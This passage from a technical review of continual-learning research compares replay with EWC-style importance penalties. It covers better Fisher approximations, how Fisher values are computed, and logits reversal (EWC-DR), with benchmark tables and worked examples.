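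| Source of replayed examples | MNIST, 5 tasks | MNIST, 10 tasks | CIFAR-10 features, 5 tasks | CIFAR-10 features, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 stored examples per class | 76 | 15 | 62 | 38 |
| Variational autoencoder | 93 | 83 | 44 | 34 |
| Ordinary GAN | 20 | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 88 | 70 | 39 | 28 |
| Joint training | 98 | 98 | 75 | 75 |

Replay with the ordinary GAN did no better on five-task MNIST than EWC had in the earlier comparisons. Krawczyk and Gepperth report that these GANs often failed to converge or suffered mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output. Training the classifier on old and new examples together therefore helps only if the old examples are good enough. The more stable Wasserstein version did much better but took about three times as long to train as the autoencoder.

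The balance between old and new examples mattered too. All the scores in the table come from runs with equal numbers of replayed and new examples, however many classes each group contained. In the last of ten single-class tasks, the new class makes up half the training examples and the nine old classes share the other half, so the new class appears nine times as often as each old class. For the generators, replaying enough examples to give every class an equal share was the most reliable remedy. For stored examples, giving them more weight in the loss helped, especially in long sequences.

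The score for stored digits over ten tasks was only 15%, much lower than Krawczyk and Gepperth had expected from other studies of the same split. They suggest that the order of the classes may be responsible, or that the network may have stayed too close to its solution for the first task. Replay can evidently fail because of choices that don't appear in a benchmark table, so a large lead for replay over penalties in one study partly reflects a well-chosen version of the method.

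Accuracy on old tasks often drops sharply when a new task begins and then recovers during training. This forgetting may not come from a poor estimate of the old loss. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which improving replay or regularization didn't remove the drop, and argues that researchers also need to change how they optimize the loss. Average final accuracy misses most of the drop because experimenters measure it after the recovery.

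### Adding a penalty to replay

Adding EWC to replay lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 in Masana and colleagues' experiments. Since replay and penalties make different errors, the combination should help if the penalty restrains the drift that imperfect replay causes. An experiment with image generators suggests that whether it helps depends on the form of the penalty.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, worked with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The models learned new classes in stages. For replay, a frozen copy of the previous model generated old images, and the current model learned to remove noise from them as the copy did. Wang and colleagues then added either the usual diagonal EWC penalty or a "rank-1" penalty, which penalizes movement only along the average gradient of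 the old task:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,\big(\mu^\top(\theta - \theta^*_A)\big)^2$$

$\mu$ is that average gradient and $c$ is a scaling factor. The formula does not penalize weight changes at right angles to $\mu$. Wang and colleagues argue that penalizing one direction is enough in these models because the gradients for different images nearly line up at high noise levels.

The scores below are Fréchet inception distances, which measure how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. ImageNet had 20 tasks and the other datasets had five.

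| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal EWC alone | 62.2 | 99.9 | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Rank-1 EWC alone | 65.2 | 96.9 | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Replay alone | 10.1 | 19.1 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Replay with diagonal EWC | 14.3 | 27.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Replay with rank-1 EWC | 7.6 | 15.4 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| Joint training | 2.6 | 5.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 |

On every dataset, adding the diagonal penalty to replay made results worse and adding the rank-1 penalty improved them. Without replay, the rank-1 penalty was little better than the diagonal one, and on MNIST it was slightly worse. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a penalty works only if old and new tasks have solutions close together. Replay moves the network towards shared solutions, and the penalty then limits the damage from flawed replayed images.

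After the model learned an ImageNet task, its score on that task worsened by an average of 46.2 points with replay alone, 25.8 with the diagonal penalty added and 15.2 with the rank-1 penalty added. Lower scores are better, so subtracting these changes from the final scores gives the average score just after learning, which was about 23 for replay alone, 48 with the diagonal penalty and 33 with the rank-1 penalty. Both penalties reduced forgetting by making new classes harder to learn, but only the rank-1 penalty reduced forgetting by more than it worsened the initial scores.

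Wang and colleagues used only three random seeds and a penalty strength of 15,000 for all tasks, and the diagonal penalty might have done better at a lower strength. The models also received the class label as an input, so they never had to choose among old and new classes, which is the classification problem where penalties and replay differ most clearly. The experiment therefore supports using a penalty to limit drift under replay, but doesn't test whether the penalty helps with that problem.

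## Experiments with better approximations than the diagonal

If the diagonal approximation causes much of the gap between EWC and replay, a penalty built on a more accurate matrix should close much of it.

A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose the old task's Fisher matrix is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the old loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$ when the weights move by $\delta$. The diagonal penalty uses only the two ones:

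| Step $\delta$ | True rise in the old loss | Diagonal penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The diagonal penalty is ten times too large for a nearly harmless step and about half as large as it should be for a damaging one. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.9 corrects the penalty for the damaging step but makes it nineteen times too large for the nearly harmless one. A diagonal penalty can therefore cause forgetting and rigidity at the same time, and tuning $\lambda$ reduces one only by making the other worse.

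This can happen even when a perfect solution exists. Suppose the old loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2)^2$, the weights start at $(0, 0)$, and the new loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 - 1)^2$. The weights $(1, -1)$ solve both tasks, and training with the full matrix reaches them. With the diagonal penalty and $\lambda = 1$, training stops at $(0.5, 0)$, where each task has a loss of 0.125. A larger $\lambda$ makes the new task worse, and a smaller one makes the old task worse. Because the old loss is exactly quadratic, its curvature is the same everywhere, and the dropped interactions are the only source of error.

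### Rotating the weights

One remedy is to describe the same weights in different coordinates. In the first example, let $u = (\theta_1 + \theta_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (\theta_1 - \theta_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The Fisher matrix for $u$ and $v$ has 1.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so a diagonal penalty on $u$ and $v$ is exact.

In *Rotate your Networks*, Liu, Masana and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to neural networks. They rotated the parameter space to make the Fisher matrix approximately diagonal, then used ordinary EWC. Finding the best rotation for all the weights together would have required the full matrix, so they built the rotation from smaller factors.

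Vitalab's *rotate your network* (2018), a short summary of the method, explains the procedure for a fully connected layer. The inputs to the layer and the gradients give an approximation of the layer's Fisher matrix. From these, the method computes two matrices, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and the network learns $W' = U_2^\top W U_1^\top$ in place of the original weights $W$. If the network applies $U_1$ before the new weights and $U_2$ after them, the layer computes

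$$U_2 W' U_1 x = U_2 U_2^\top W U_1^\top U_1 x = W x$$

because a rotation multiplied by its transpose cancels out. The network's answers don't change, but its weights now interact less, so the diagonal approximation loses less information.

According to Vitalab, the method worked better than standard EWC on several datasets. That supports the idea that interactions between parameters matter, but an improvement over EWC doesn't show how much the rotation narrows the gap between EWC and replay.

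### Kronecker-factored curvature

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, kept the interactions between weights in the same layer and dropped those between layers. For a single example, the curvature matrix of layer $l$ splits exactly into two smaller matrices:

$$H_l = \left(a_{l-1} a_{l-1}^\top\right) \otimes \mathcal{H}_l$$

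Here $a_{l-1}$ is the list of inputs to the layer, and $\mathcal{H}_l$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before the nonlinearity. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. For a full dataset, Ritter and colleagues average each factor separately and then take the Kronecker product of the averages. This approximation is exact only if the two factors vary independently across examples.

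A layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs has 78,400 weights, so its full curvature matrix has about 6.1 billion entries. The two factors together have only about 625,000, which saves a lot of memory but is still about eight times as many entries as the diagonal has.

After each task, Ritter and colleagues add the new curvature to a running sum and centre a single penalty on the latest weights, much as online EWC does. They compared this Kronecker-factored penalty with the diagonal version on 50 permuted MNIST tasks, using a deliberately small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The Kronecker-factored penalty reached an average accuracy of over 90% across all 50 tasks, almost as high as joint training, while the diagonal version did substantially worse.

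They also varied the penalty strength $\lambda$, which should equal 1 if the approximation is good. With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on the first task declined under both penalties, though more slowly with the Kronecker factors. The best value for the Kronecker version was 3, which gave similar accuracy on the first and the most recent task. At 100, the network remembered the first task perfectly but couldn't learn new ones well. No setting gave the diagonal version a comparable balance, as one would expect from the two-weight example. At all three strengths, it scored lower than the Kronecker version on both the first and the most recent task.

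*Laplace Redux* (2021) reports a similar ranking on ten permuted tasks. The Kronecker-factored version, with the prior's strength tuned automatically during training, averaged about 96% accuracy, the highest of the methods compared.

Diagonal penalties already roughly matched replay on permuted MNIST in the domain-incremental condition. The 50-task result therefore shows that a better approximation keeps a small network accurate over a much longer sequence of tasks, but it provides little evidence about benchmarks where replay has a large lead.

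#### Five datasets with task identity

Ritter and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network on five ten-class datasets in order: MNIST, notMNIST (letters in various fonts), Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and CIFAR-10. Each dataset had its own output layer, so the test was task-incremental. These are the accuracies after the last task, in percent:

| Method | MNIST | notMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Average |
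|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SI | 87.3 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 77.2 |
| EWC, separate diagonal penalties | 97.8 | 94.7 | 89.1 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 83.0 |
| Single diagonal penalty | 96.5 | 93.4 | 88.1 | 81.8 | 53.8 | 82.7 |
| Single Kronecker-factored penalty | 97.2 | 94.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 59.1 | 85.4 |

The single Kronecker-factored penalty raised the average by 2.7 points over the single diagonal penalty. About two-thirds of the total gain came from the last two datasets, SVHN and CIFAR-10. EWC with separate diagonal penalties retained slightly more of its performance on MNIST than the single Kronecker-factored penalty, but scored almost six points lower on CIFAR-10. So the diagonal's main fault in this experiment was that it penalized changes that would have helped with later tasks and done little harm to earlier ones.

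In the same experiments, Ritter and colleagues partly tested the effect of stale curvature by returning to the old data after every task and recalculating all the curvature at the latest weights. This version averaged 82.6% with the diagonal and 85.4% with the Kronecker factors, practically the same as the versions that kept the old values. Recalculating made no significant difference on permuted MNIST either. On these benchmarks, ignoring interactions between weights hurt performance more than keeping curvature values from earlier tasks. However, because they recalculated the curvature only between tasks, it could still go stale while the network trained on a task.

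#### Two tasks in one output layer

The class-incremental test was disjoint MNIST, whose first task is the digits 0 to 4 and whose second is 5 to 9. The network used one ten-way output layer for both tasks. Other researchers had reported just over 50% accuracy for EWC on this benchmark, about what a network gets if it learns only one of the two tasks. They attributed this to the output biases, the constants added to each class's score. Training on the first task makes the biases for 5 to 9 strongly negative, and training on the second can then overcorrect by making the biases for 0 to 4 strongly negative.

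Ritter and colleagues did significantly better than the earlier result even with a diagonal penalty, after trying penalty strengths from 1 to 1,000,000 and adjusting the second task's learning rate for each one. So EWC doesn't have to collapse to the score of a single task when there are only two tasks and the tuning is thorough. Replacing the diagonal with Kronecker factors gave only a small further improvement.

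Ritter and colleagues didn't compare their penalties with replay. Lesort and colleagues tested an EWC variant that, like those penalties, keeps some interactions within layers, but without task identity it performed far worse than replay.

### A rank-1 Fisher matrix

The Kronecker factors still omit interactions between layers. A rank-1 matrix can include them, because it describes a single direction in the space of all the weights. In the two-weight example, keeping only the direction $(1, 1)$ gives the correct penalty of 1.9 for the damaging step and zero for the nearly harmless one. A rank-1 matrix approximates the curvature well when one direction accounts for most of it.

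Wang and colleagues checked whether this holds for diffusion models by training one on MNIST that was small enough to compute its full matrix. They used the gradients of 1,024 samples at each of several noise levels. The curvature in the strongest direction was typically ten to a hundred times as large as in any other. They then measured each approximation's error relative to the size of the full matrix. The diagonal's error was close to 1 at every noise level, and replacing the matrix with zeros would give an error of 1. The rank-1 approximation had a lower error at middle and high noise levels.

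Despite this, the rank-1 penalty didn't reduce forgetting unless the model also used replay. The table shows how much the Fréchet inception distance for each task worsened between the end of training on it and the end of the sequence, averaged over tasks.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal penalty | 51.1 | 81.7 | 74.4 | 34.2 |
| Rank-1 penalty | 58.3 | 82.1 | 77.4 | 41.3 |
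| Replay alone | 2.3 | 3.9 | 16.6 | 46.2 |
| Replay with diagonal penalty | 5.2 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
| Replay with rank-1 penalty | 0.6 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 15.2 |

Without replay, the rank-1 penalty led to slightly more forgetting than the diagonal on all four datasets, though with three random seeds most of these differences are within the noise. With replay, it cut forgetting by more than half relative to the diagonal on the three smaller datasets. A better curvature approximation alone therefore doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' best results. One possible reason is that a rank-1 penalty restricts the weights in only one direction, so they can drift a long way in the others, and replay limits movement in some of those.

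A related approach stores several gradients from each old task. In *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) remove from each training step the component that would interfere with those tasks, using the Fisher matrix to measure interference. Each stored gradient covers all the weights, so it retains some information about how they act together. They still use a diagonal Fisher matrix to save computation, and leave Kronecker-factored versions to future work.

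### The full Fisher matrix in a small network

De Haan and colleagues used the full Fisher matrix instead of an approximation in the small network where they had looked for stale curvature. The network has about 55,000 weights, so the matrix has about three billion entries. They compared fine-tuning, ordinary EWC, the full-matrix penalty and equilibrium Fisher control on two split MNIST tasks in the class-incremental condition.

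All four started from the same weights at the end of the first task. De Haan and colleagues adjusted the training so that each reached 90% accuracy on the second task after the same number of steps. Otherwise, a very strong penalty can appear to prevent forgetting only because it keeps the network from learning the new task.

They first measured how closely the diagonal matched the full matrix, using

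$$\frac{\langle D, F \rangle}{\lVert D \rVert\, \lVert F \rVert}$$

where $\langle D, F \rangle$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means the matrices are the same apart from scale. The match was about 0.09 for EWC's diagonal and about 0.01 for the identity matrix, which treats all weights as equally important. For the two-weight matrix, the match is 0.74, so by this measure the toy example greatly understates the problem.

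A match of 0.09 means the diagonal entries make up less than 1% of the sum of the squared entries in the full matrix. The error in EWC's penalty depends on which way the weights move, and many of the interactions may involve directions in which training on the new task hardly moves them, so the penalty isn't necessarily wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Better curvature did reduce forgetting. The old task's own loss rose most under fine-tuning, less under EWC, and less again under the full-matrix penalty.

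By contrast, the class-incremental loss, in which the classes of both tasks compete, fell as the network learned the new classes, levelled off, and then rose again under fine-tuning, EWC and the full-matrix penalty. De Haan and colleagues attribute the rise to new examples pushing down the scores of old classes. Class-incremental accuracy also failed to converge under these three methods, and only equilibrium Fisher control converged.

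The full-matrix experiment is the most direct evidence that the diagonal approximation isn't the main cause of EWC's class-incremental failure, because EWC still fails when the penalty includes all the interactions between weights. But this is one small experiment with two tasks, run by researchers who were proposing a rival method. Using the full matrix also doesn't remove other sources of error, because the penalty is still a quadratic formula fixed at the old weights.

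### Sampling the posterior

A learner that passed on the exact posterior from task to task wouldn't need EWC's quadratic approximation. It would learn as much as if it had trained on all the data together, even in the class-incremental condition. Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, tried to get as close to this as they could in a very small network.

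They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing samples from a complicated probability distribution. It treats a setting of the weights as a ball on a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior probability, so likely settings lie in valleys. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, tracks its motion for a fixed number of small steps, and accepts or rejects the new position with a random test. After many repetitions, the positions are distributed according to the true posterior, including separate valleys that a single Gaussian would miss. The method is widely regarded as the gold standard for Bayesian neural networks, but it's too slow for most practical networks.

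The samples alone can't serve as a prior for the next task, because the algorithm needs a smooth formula that gives a probability for any setting of the weights. Kessler and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of several Gaussians to the samples from each task and used it as the prior for the next. They ran 20 chains per task, each with 1,000 discarded steps followed by 10,000 sampling steps.

The data were points on a plane, divided into five tasks with the same two classes, so the test was domain-incremental. The network had ten hidden units. When trained on all five tasks together, it classified every test point correctly, so one set of weights could solve all five.

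A network trained on one task after another with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo still forgot the earlier tasks. Over ten random seeds, it did hardly better than variational continual learning, which needs less computation because it approximates the posterior with a single Gaussian and ignores interactions between weights. Variational continual learning with a separate output layer for each task did clearly better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so knowing the task identity helped more than a much richer description of the posterior. A second set of toy tasks gave similar results.

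Kessler and colleagues checked that the chains had converged and that weights drawn from the fitted mixture performed as well on the current task as the original samples. They conclude that the error came from fitting the mixture, which gave too little probability to regions of the posterior needed for later tasks. A mixture can fit the typical solutions to the first task well and still miss an unusual one that also solves the second.

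The experiment shows that an approximation far more detailed than EWC's can fail even on a problem with two-dimensional inputs and a network with ten hidden units. It doesn't show that exact Bayesian learning forgets, because only the first task used the exact posterior and every later task began with an approximate prior.

#### A misspecified model and unequal tasks

Kessler and colleagues also give an example in which performance on the old task falls even though the Bayesian calculation is exact. A model estimates a single number from noisy observations. The 110 observations in the first task average −1, and the 110 in the second average 1. The estimate is close to −1 after the first task but close to 0 after the second, which is wrong for both. They call the model misspecified because one number can't describe two different averages.

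Unequal amounts of data make the result worse for the smaller task. With 20 observations from the first task and 200 from the second, the final estimate is about 0.82, which is 0.18 from the second task's average but 1.82 from the first's. Kessler and colleagues derive a similar effect for neural networks, in which a large new dataset outweighs the prior. The derivation assumes a quadratic loss and a network approximately linear in its weights. It also assumes that the best weights drift randomly over time, which by itself makes the model discount older data.

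Misspecification and imbalance explain little of the gap between penalties and replay on standard benchmarks. In the one-number example, joint training on the same 220 observations would give the same answer, because the exact posterior doesn't depend on the order of the data. The two problems therefore lower the best achievable result for every method that uses the same model and weights all observations equally. On split MNIST, joint training reaches about 98%, so the network can represent a good solution, and the tasks are close to equal in size.

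From these results, Kessler and colleagues argue against passing a posterior over weights from task to task. Their alternative, ProtoCL, describes each class by a Gaussian in the network's feature space and updates the class averages exactly. It scored 93.7% on class-incremental split MNIST, against 33.0% for variational continual learning. But ProtoCL also trains on 200 stored examples per task to stop its features from drifting. Variational continual learning with stored examples averaged 53.0%, with large variation between runs. Much of ProtoCL's lead therefore seems to come from how it represents classes, though the comparison doesn't show how well it would work without stored examples.

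### Which test conditions benefit

Better curvature approximations help most clearly when the network is given the task identity. The remaining problem in that setting is to protect old solutions without blocking new ones, and modeling the interactions between weights shows which changes are safe. Replay already has little or no lead in this setting, so the improvement does little to explain the gap between replay and importance-penalty methods.

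The evidence is mixed in the domain-incremental condition. Kronecker factors helped a great deal on permuted MNIST, where the tasks interfere less, but the much more detailed posterior approximation failed on the toy tasks. The most informative missing test is a Kronecker-factored penalty on domain-incremental split MNIST, where diagonal penalties trail replay by about 30 points. It would show how much of that gap comes from ignoring interactions between parameters.

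In the class-incremental condition, Kronecker factors brought small gains, and even the full Fisher matrix didn't make the loss converge. The diagonal approximation does cause forgetting and rigidity, but these experiments suggest it accounts for only a small part of the gap with replay in this condition, where the gap is largest.

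## Experiments on how the Fisher values are computed

A penalty that uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix still needs accurate values on that diagonal. Kirkpatrick and colleagues didn't explain how they computed theirs and released no official code. According to van de Ven, later papers rarely explain it either. He found several versions online and compared five of them. He concluded that researchers could probably improve many published EWC scores by computing the Fisher information differently. If so, part of the gap between EWC and replay comes from the implementation.

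### Five computations

The five versions differ in how they average the squared sensitivities that define the Fisher value. In the formulas below, $g_i(x,y)$ is how sensitive the log-probability of label $y$ for image $x$ is to weight $i$, $N$ is the number of old training images, and $p$ is the trained network's probability.

| Computation | Importance of weight $i$ |
|---|---|
| Exact | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, g_i(x,y)^2$ |
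| Exact on 500 samples | the same, averaged over 500 random images |
| Sampled labels | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_x g_i(x,c_x)^2$, with $c_x$ drawn from $p(\cdot \mid x)$ |
| Empirical | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} g_i(x,y)^2$, with $y$ the correct label |
| Squared mini-batch gradients | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{B} \big(\sum_{(x,y)\in B} g_i(x,y)\big)^2$, over $M$ mini-batches $B$ |

The exact version needs a separate gradient for every possible label of every image, so a task with 10,000 images and two classes takes 20,000 gradients. Sampling one label per image halves that number and still gives the exact value on average. The empirical Fisher also needs one gradient per image, but uses the correct training label. Chaudhry and colleagues recommended it for EWC because it takes less computation and because a well-trained network's predictions should be close to the correct labels.

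The last version adds up the gradients of a whole mini-batch before squaring them, while the other four need the gradient of each image separately. Van de Ven suspects that this version arose because PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, normally returns only the combined gradient of a mini-batch. He finds it in the code of Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular continual learning libraries, and thinks it is probably the most common version in the field.

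### Why the correct labels give the wrong values

Suppose a network chooses between two answers and gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. With respect to the correct answer's raw score, the squared sensitivity is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$ for the correct label and $0.99^2 = 0.9801$ for the wrong one. The true Fisher value weights these by the network's probabilities:

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9801 = 0.0099$$

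The empirical Fisher uses only the correct label and gives 0.0001, which is 1/99 of the true value. Nearly all of the true value comes from the label to which the network assigns a low probability.

| Probability of the correct answer | True value | Empirical value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

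Multiplying $\lambda$ by 99 would fix the problem if the network were equally confident about every image, but its confidence varies. The third and fifth rows have the same true value, yet the empirical value is almost 10,000 times larger for the image that the network gets badly wrong. With empirical values, EWC mainly protects the weights that affect the network's mistakes.

Chaudhry and colleagues' defence can hold if the network makes as many mistakes as its probabilities imply. For example, if it gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 on each of 100 images and is right about 99 of them, the average empirical value is $(99 \times 0.0001 + 0.9801)/100 = 0.0099$, exactly the true value. But a large network often gets nearly all its training images right, and if it gets all 100 right, the average drops to 0.0001.

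Kunstner, Hennig and Balles made the general case against the empirical Fisher in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019), a study of optimization methods that use the Fisher matrix to rescale training steps. For a classifier, the true Fisher depends on the predicted probabilities and captures part of the loss's curvature, while the empirical Fisher depends on the prediction errors and generally doesn't capture curvature. They argued that the conditions under which the two agree are unlikely to hold in practice.

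Van de Ven thinks this warning hasn't reached continual learning researchers. Some now know of it but still use the empirical Fisher. Garg and colleagues, for example, cite the criticism but consider the empirical version practical for continual learning.

### Squaring the gradient of a whole mini-batch

If two images have gradients of +1 and −1 for some weight, the average of their squares is 1, but the square of their average is 0. More generally, suppose the gradients for a weight are uncorrelated across images, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected square of the average over $b$ images is

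$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{g}^2\big] = \mu^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{b}$$

while the average of the squares is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. At the end of training, the mean gradient over the old data is close to zero, so mainly the second term remains. With 128 images per mini-batch, the importance shrinks to about 1/128 of the empirical value. An empirical value of 0.0001 becomes about 0.0000008, roughly 12,700 times smaller than the true value of 0.0099.

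This calculation assumes that the code averages the gradients over the mini-batch. Van de Ven's formula sums them, which would make the result about 128 times larger than the empirical value. PyCIL averages them because it uses PyTorch's cross-entropy loss, which takes the mean by default.

*Source code for begin.algorithms.ewc.graphs*, from a library for continual learning on graph data, follows a similar pattern. It squares the mini-batch gradient, multiplies it by the number of items in the mini-batch, and divides by the total number of items. This gives larger mini-batches more weight but doesn't undo the shrinkage. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Implementation of Elastic Weight Consolidation / Fisher information matrix*, a member of ContinualAI, the association behind Avalanche, describes the importance as "the squared gradient averaged over each minibatch", which could mean squaring before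 or after averaging.

Unlike the error from using correct labels, this shrinkage is nearly the same for every weight whose mean gradient is close to zero, so a larger $\lambda$ can largely compensate for it. The estimate also isn't necessarily very noisy. A task with 10,000 images has 79 mini-batches, and if their gradients are roughly normally distributed, the average of their squares is typically off by about 16%.

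### Results on split MNIST and split CIFAR-10

Van de Ven tested the five versions on split MNIST and split CIFAR-10 in the task-incremental condition. He used a network of the same size as in the earlier comparisons for MNIST and a reduced ResNet-18, trained from scratch, for CIFAR-10. He trained each network for 2,000 steps per task and ran every experiment with 30 random seeds. The table gives the average final accuracy at each version's best $\lambda$, with standard errors for CIFAR-10.

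| Computation | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Total training time, CIFAR-10 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact on 500 samples | 98.93 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| Sampled labels | 99.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Squared mini-batch gradients | 99.11 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

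On split MNIST, how the Fisher values were computed made no real difference to the best score, but the mini-batch version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. This is more consistent with averaging the gradients than with summing them, although the low values of the empirical Fisher also raise the best $\lambda$.

Van de Ven therefore warns against copying $\lambda$ from another paper. If one program's importance values are 12,700 times smaller than another's, a $\lambda$ of 1,000 in the first program has the same effect as a $\lambda$ of about 0.08 in the second. The penalty could then have almost no effect without the experimenter noticing.

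On split CIFAR-10, exact computation beat the empirical Fisher by 1.6 points. This difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs were independent, though Van de Ven considers it substantial. Using the same seeds for both versions could make the evidence somewhat stronger. The empirical and mini-batch versions scored almost the same, as expected if the mini-batch values are roughly the empirical values divided by a constant.

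Sampled labels did worse than the exact calculation, which is a little surprising because sampling gives the right value on average. The gap may be chance, but it may also come from sampling noise. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9999, drawing one label for each of 10,000 images produces only one wrong label on average, and that draw supplies almost the entire estimate. The exact calculation includes both labels for every image, so it can give a steadier estimate even with 500 images.

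Training with either the mini-batch shortcut or the exact calculation on 500 images took about 40 seconds longer than training without a penalty, whereas training with the exact calculation on all the images took 345 seconds longer. Van de Ven recommends using fewer images and keeping the rest of the calculation exact.

Even the worst version of EWC raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 14 points, so in this condition, how the Fisher values are computed matters much less than using a penalty at all.

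### When confidence makes importance vanish

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, blame EWC's poor performance on these very small importance values. For the weights $w_k$ that lead to the output unit for class $k$, they write the importance as

$$\Omega_{w_k} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p_k - y_k)^2 \left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^2\right]$$

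where $z_k$ is the raw score, $p_k$ is the probability, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, then $p_k - y_k$ is close to zero for every class. The importance vanishes even for the weights that produced the correct answer. This happens often because EWC measures importance on training images right after the network has learned them.

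Liu and Chang find a different fault in MAS, which measures how the length of the vector of raw scores changes with each weight. If an image scores 5 for the correct class and 0 and −10 for two others, the probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.00003%. MAS multiplies the sensitivity of each score by its absolute value, so the third class's weights get twice the importance of the correct class's weights. They call this redundant protection, because the third score could change a lot with almost no effect on the probabilities. Protecting it may make new tasks harder to learn.

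Benzing (2022), in *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, presents theoretical and experimental evidence that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information. For SI, the relation comes from a bias in its importance estimate. As the Fisher value approaches zero, its square root shrinks more slowly (the square root of 0.0099 is about 0.1), which might help explain why MAS often beats EWC. This account of MAS is hard to reconcile with Liu and Chang's in the output layer, because the square root of the Fisher still approaches zero as confidence grows, while the raw scores in their formula don't.

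### Reversing the scores

Liu and Chang's remedy, logits reversal, changes the sign of every raw score ("logit") while the program computes importance:

$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{e^{-z_k}}{\sum_j e^{-z_j}}, \qquad \Omega^{\text{LR}}_{w_k} = \mathbb{E}\left[(y_k - \tilde{p}_k)^2 \left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_k}\right)^2\right]$$

The network's actual predictions don't change. Liu and Chang call EWC with these importance values EWC-DR, short for "EWC Done Right".

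In the two-answer example, reversal changes the correct answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.01, so its squared sensitivity becomes $(1 - 0.01)^2 = 0.9801$. The true Fisher calculation has the same squared sensitivity for the wrong label, but multiplies it by that label's probability of 0.01. With two classes, logits reversal therefore keeps only the wrong label's term, without its weight, while the empirical Fisher keeps only the correct label's. This makes EWC-DR a different measure of importance rather than a more accurate estimate of the Fisher information.

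Reversal prevents importance from vanishing, but it doesn't always fix redundant protection. In the three-class example, the scores become −5, 0 and 10, and the third class gets a reversed probability of 0.99995. Its weights then receive almost the same importance as the correct class's weights. When the network is confident, the reversed probabilities of the wrong classes must add up to almost 1, so Liu and Chang's argument that each one stays small holds only if the total is spread over many classes.

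Their own measurements show an improvement over MAS. They added up the importance of the output weights for each of five classes, using CIFAR-100 training images from one of them:

| Method | Correct class | Other four classes together | Correct class's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.219 | 0.170 | 56% |
| MAS | 25.48 | 51.31 | 33% |
| EWC-DR | 41.38 | 25.48 | 62% |

EWC's values were tiny, but the correct class's share of the total was almost as large as under EWC-DR. A larger $\lambda$ could make up for the low total, so these figures alone don't prove that EWC protects the wrong output weights.

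### Class-incremental results

Liu and Chang trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-100, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and on Tiny ImageNet. In one set-up, the first task contained half the classes and five equal tasks followed. In another, all classes were divided equally among ten tasks. These are the final class-incremental accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-100, half first | CIFAR-100, ten equal tasks | ImageNet subset, half first | ImageNet subset, ten equal tasks | Tiny ImageNet, half first | Tiny ImageNet, ten equal tasks |
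|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 14.6 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Online EWC | 29.7 | 17.5 | 23.6 | 12.8 | 27.0 | 16.8 |
| SI | 19.3 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| MAS | 35.4 | 23.4 | 21.1 | 24.4 | 25.5 | 11.6 |
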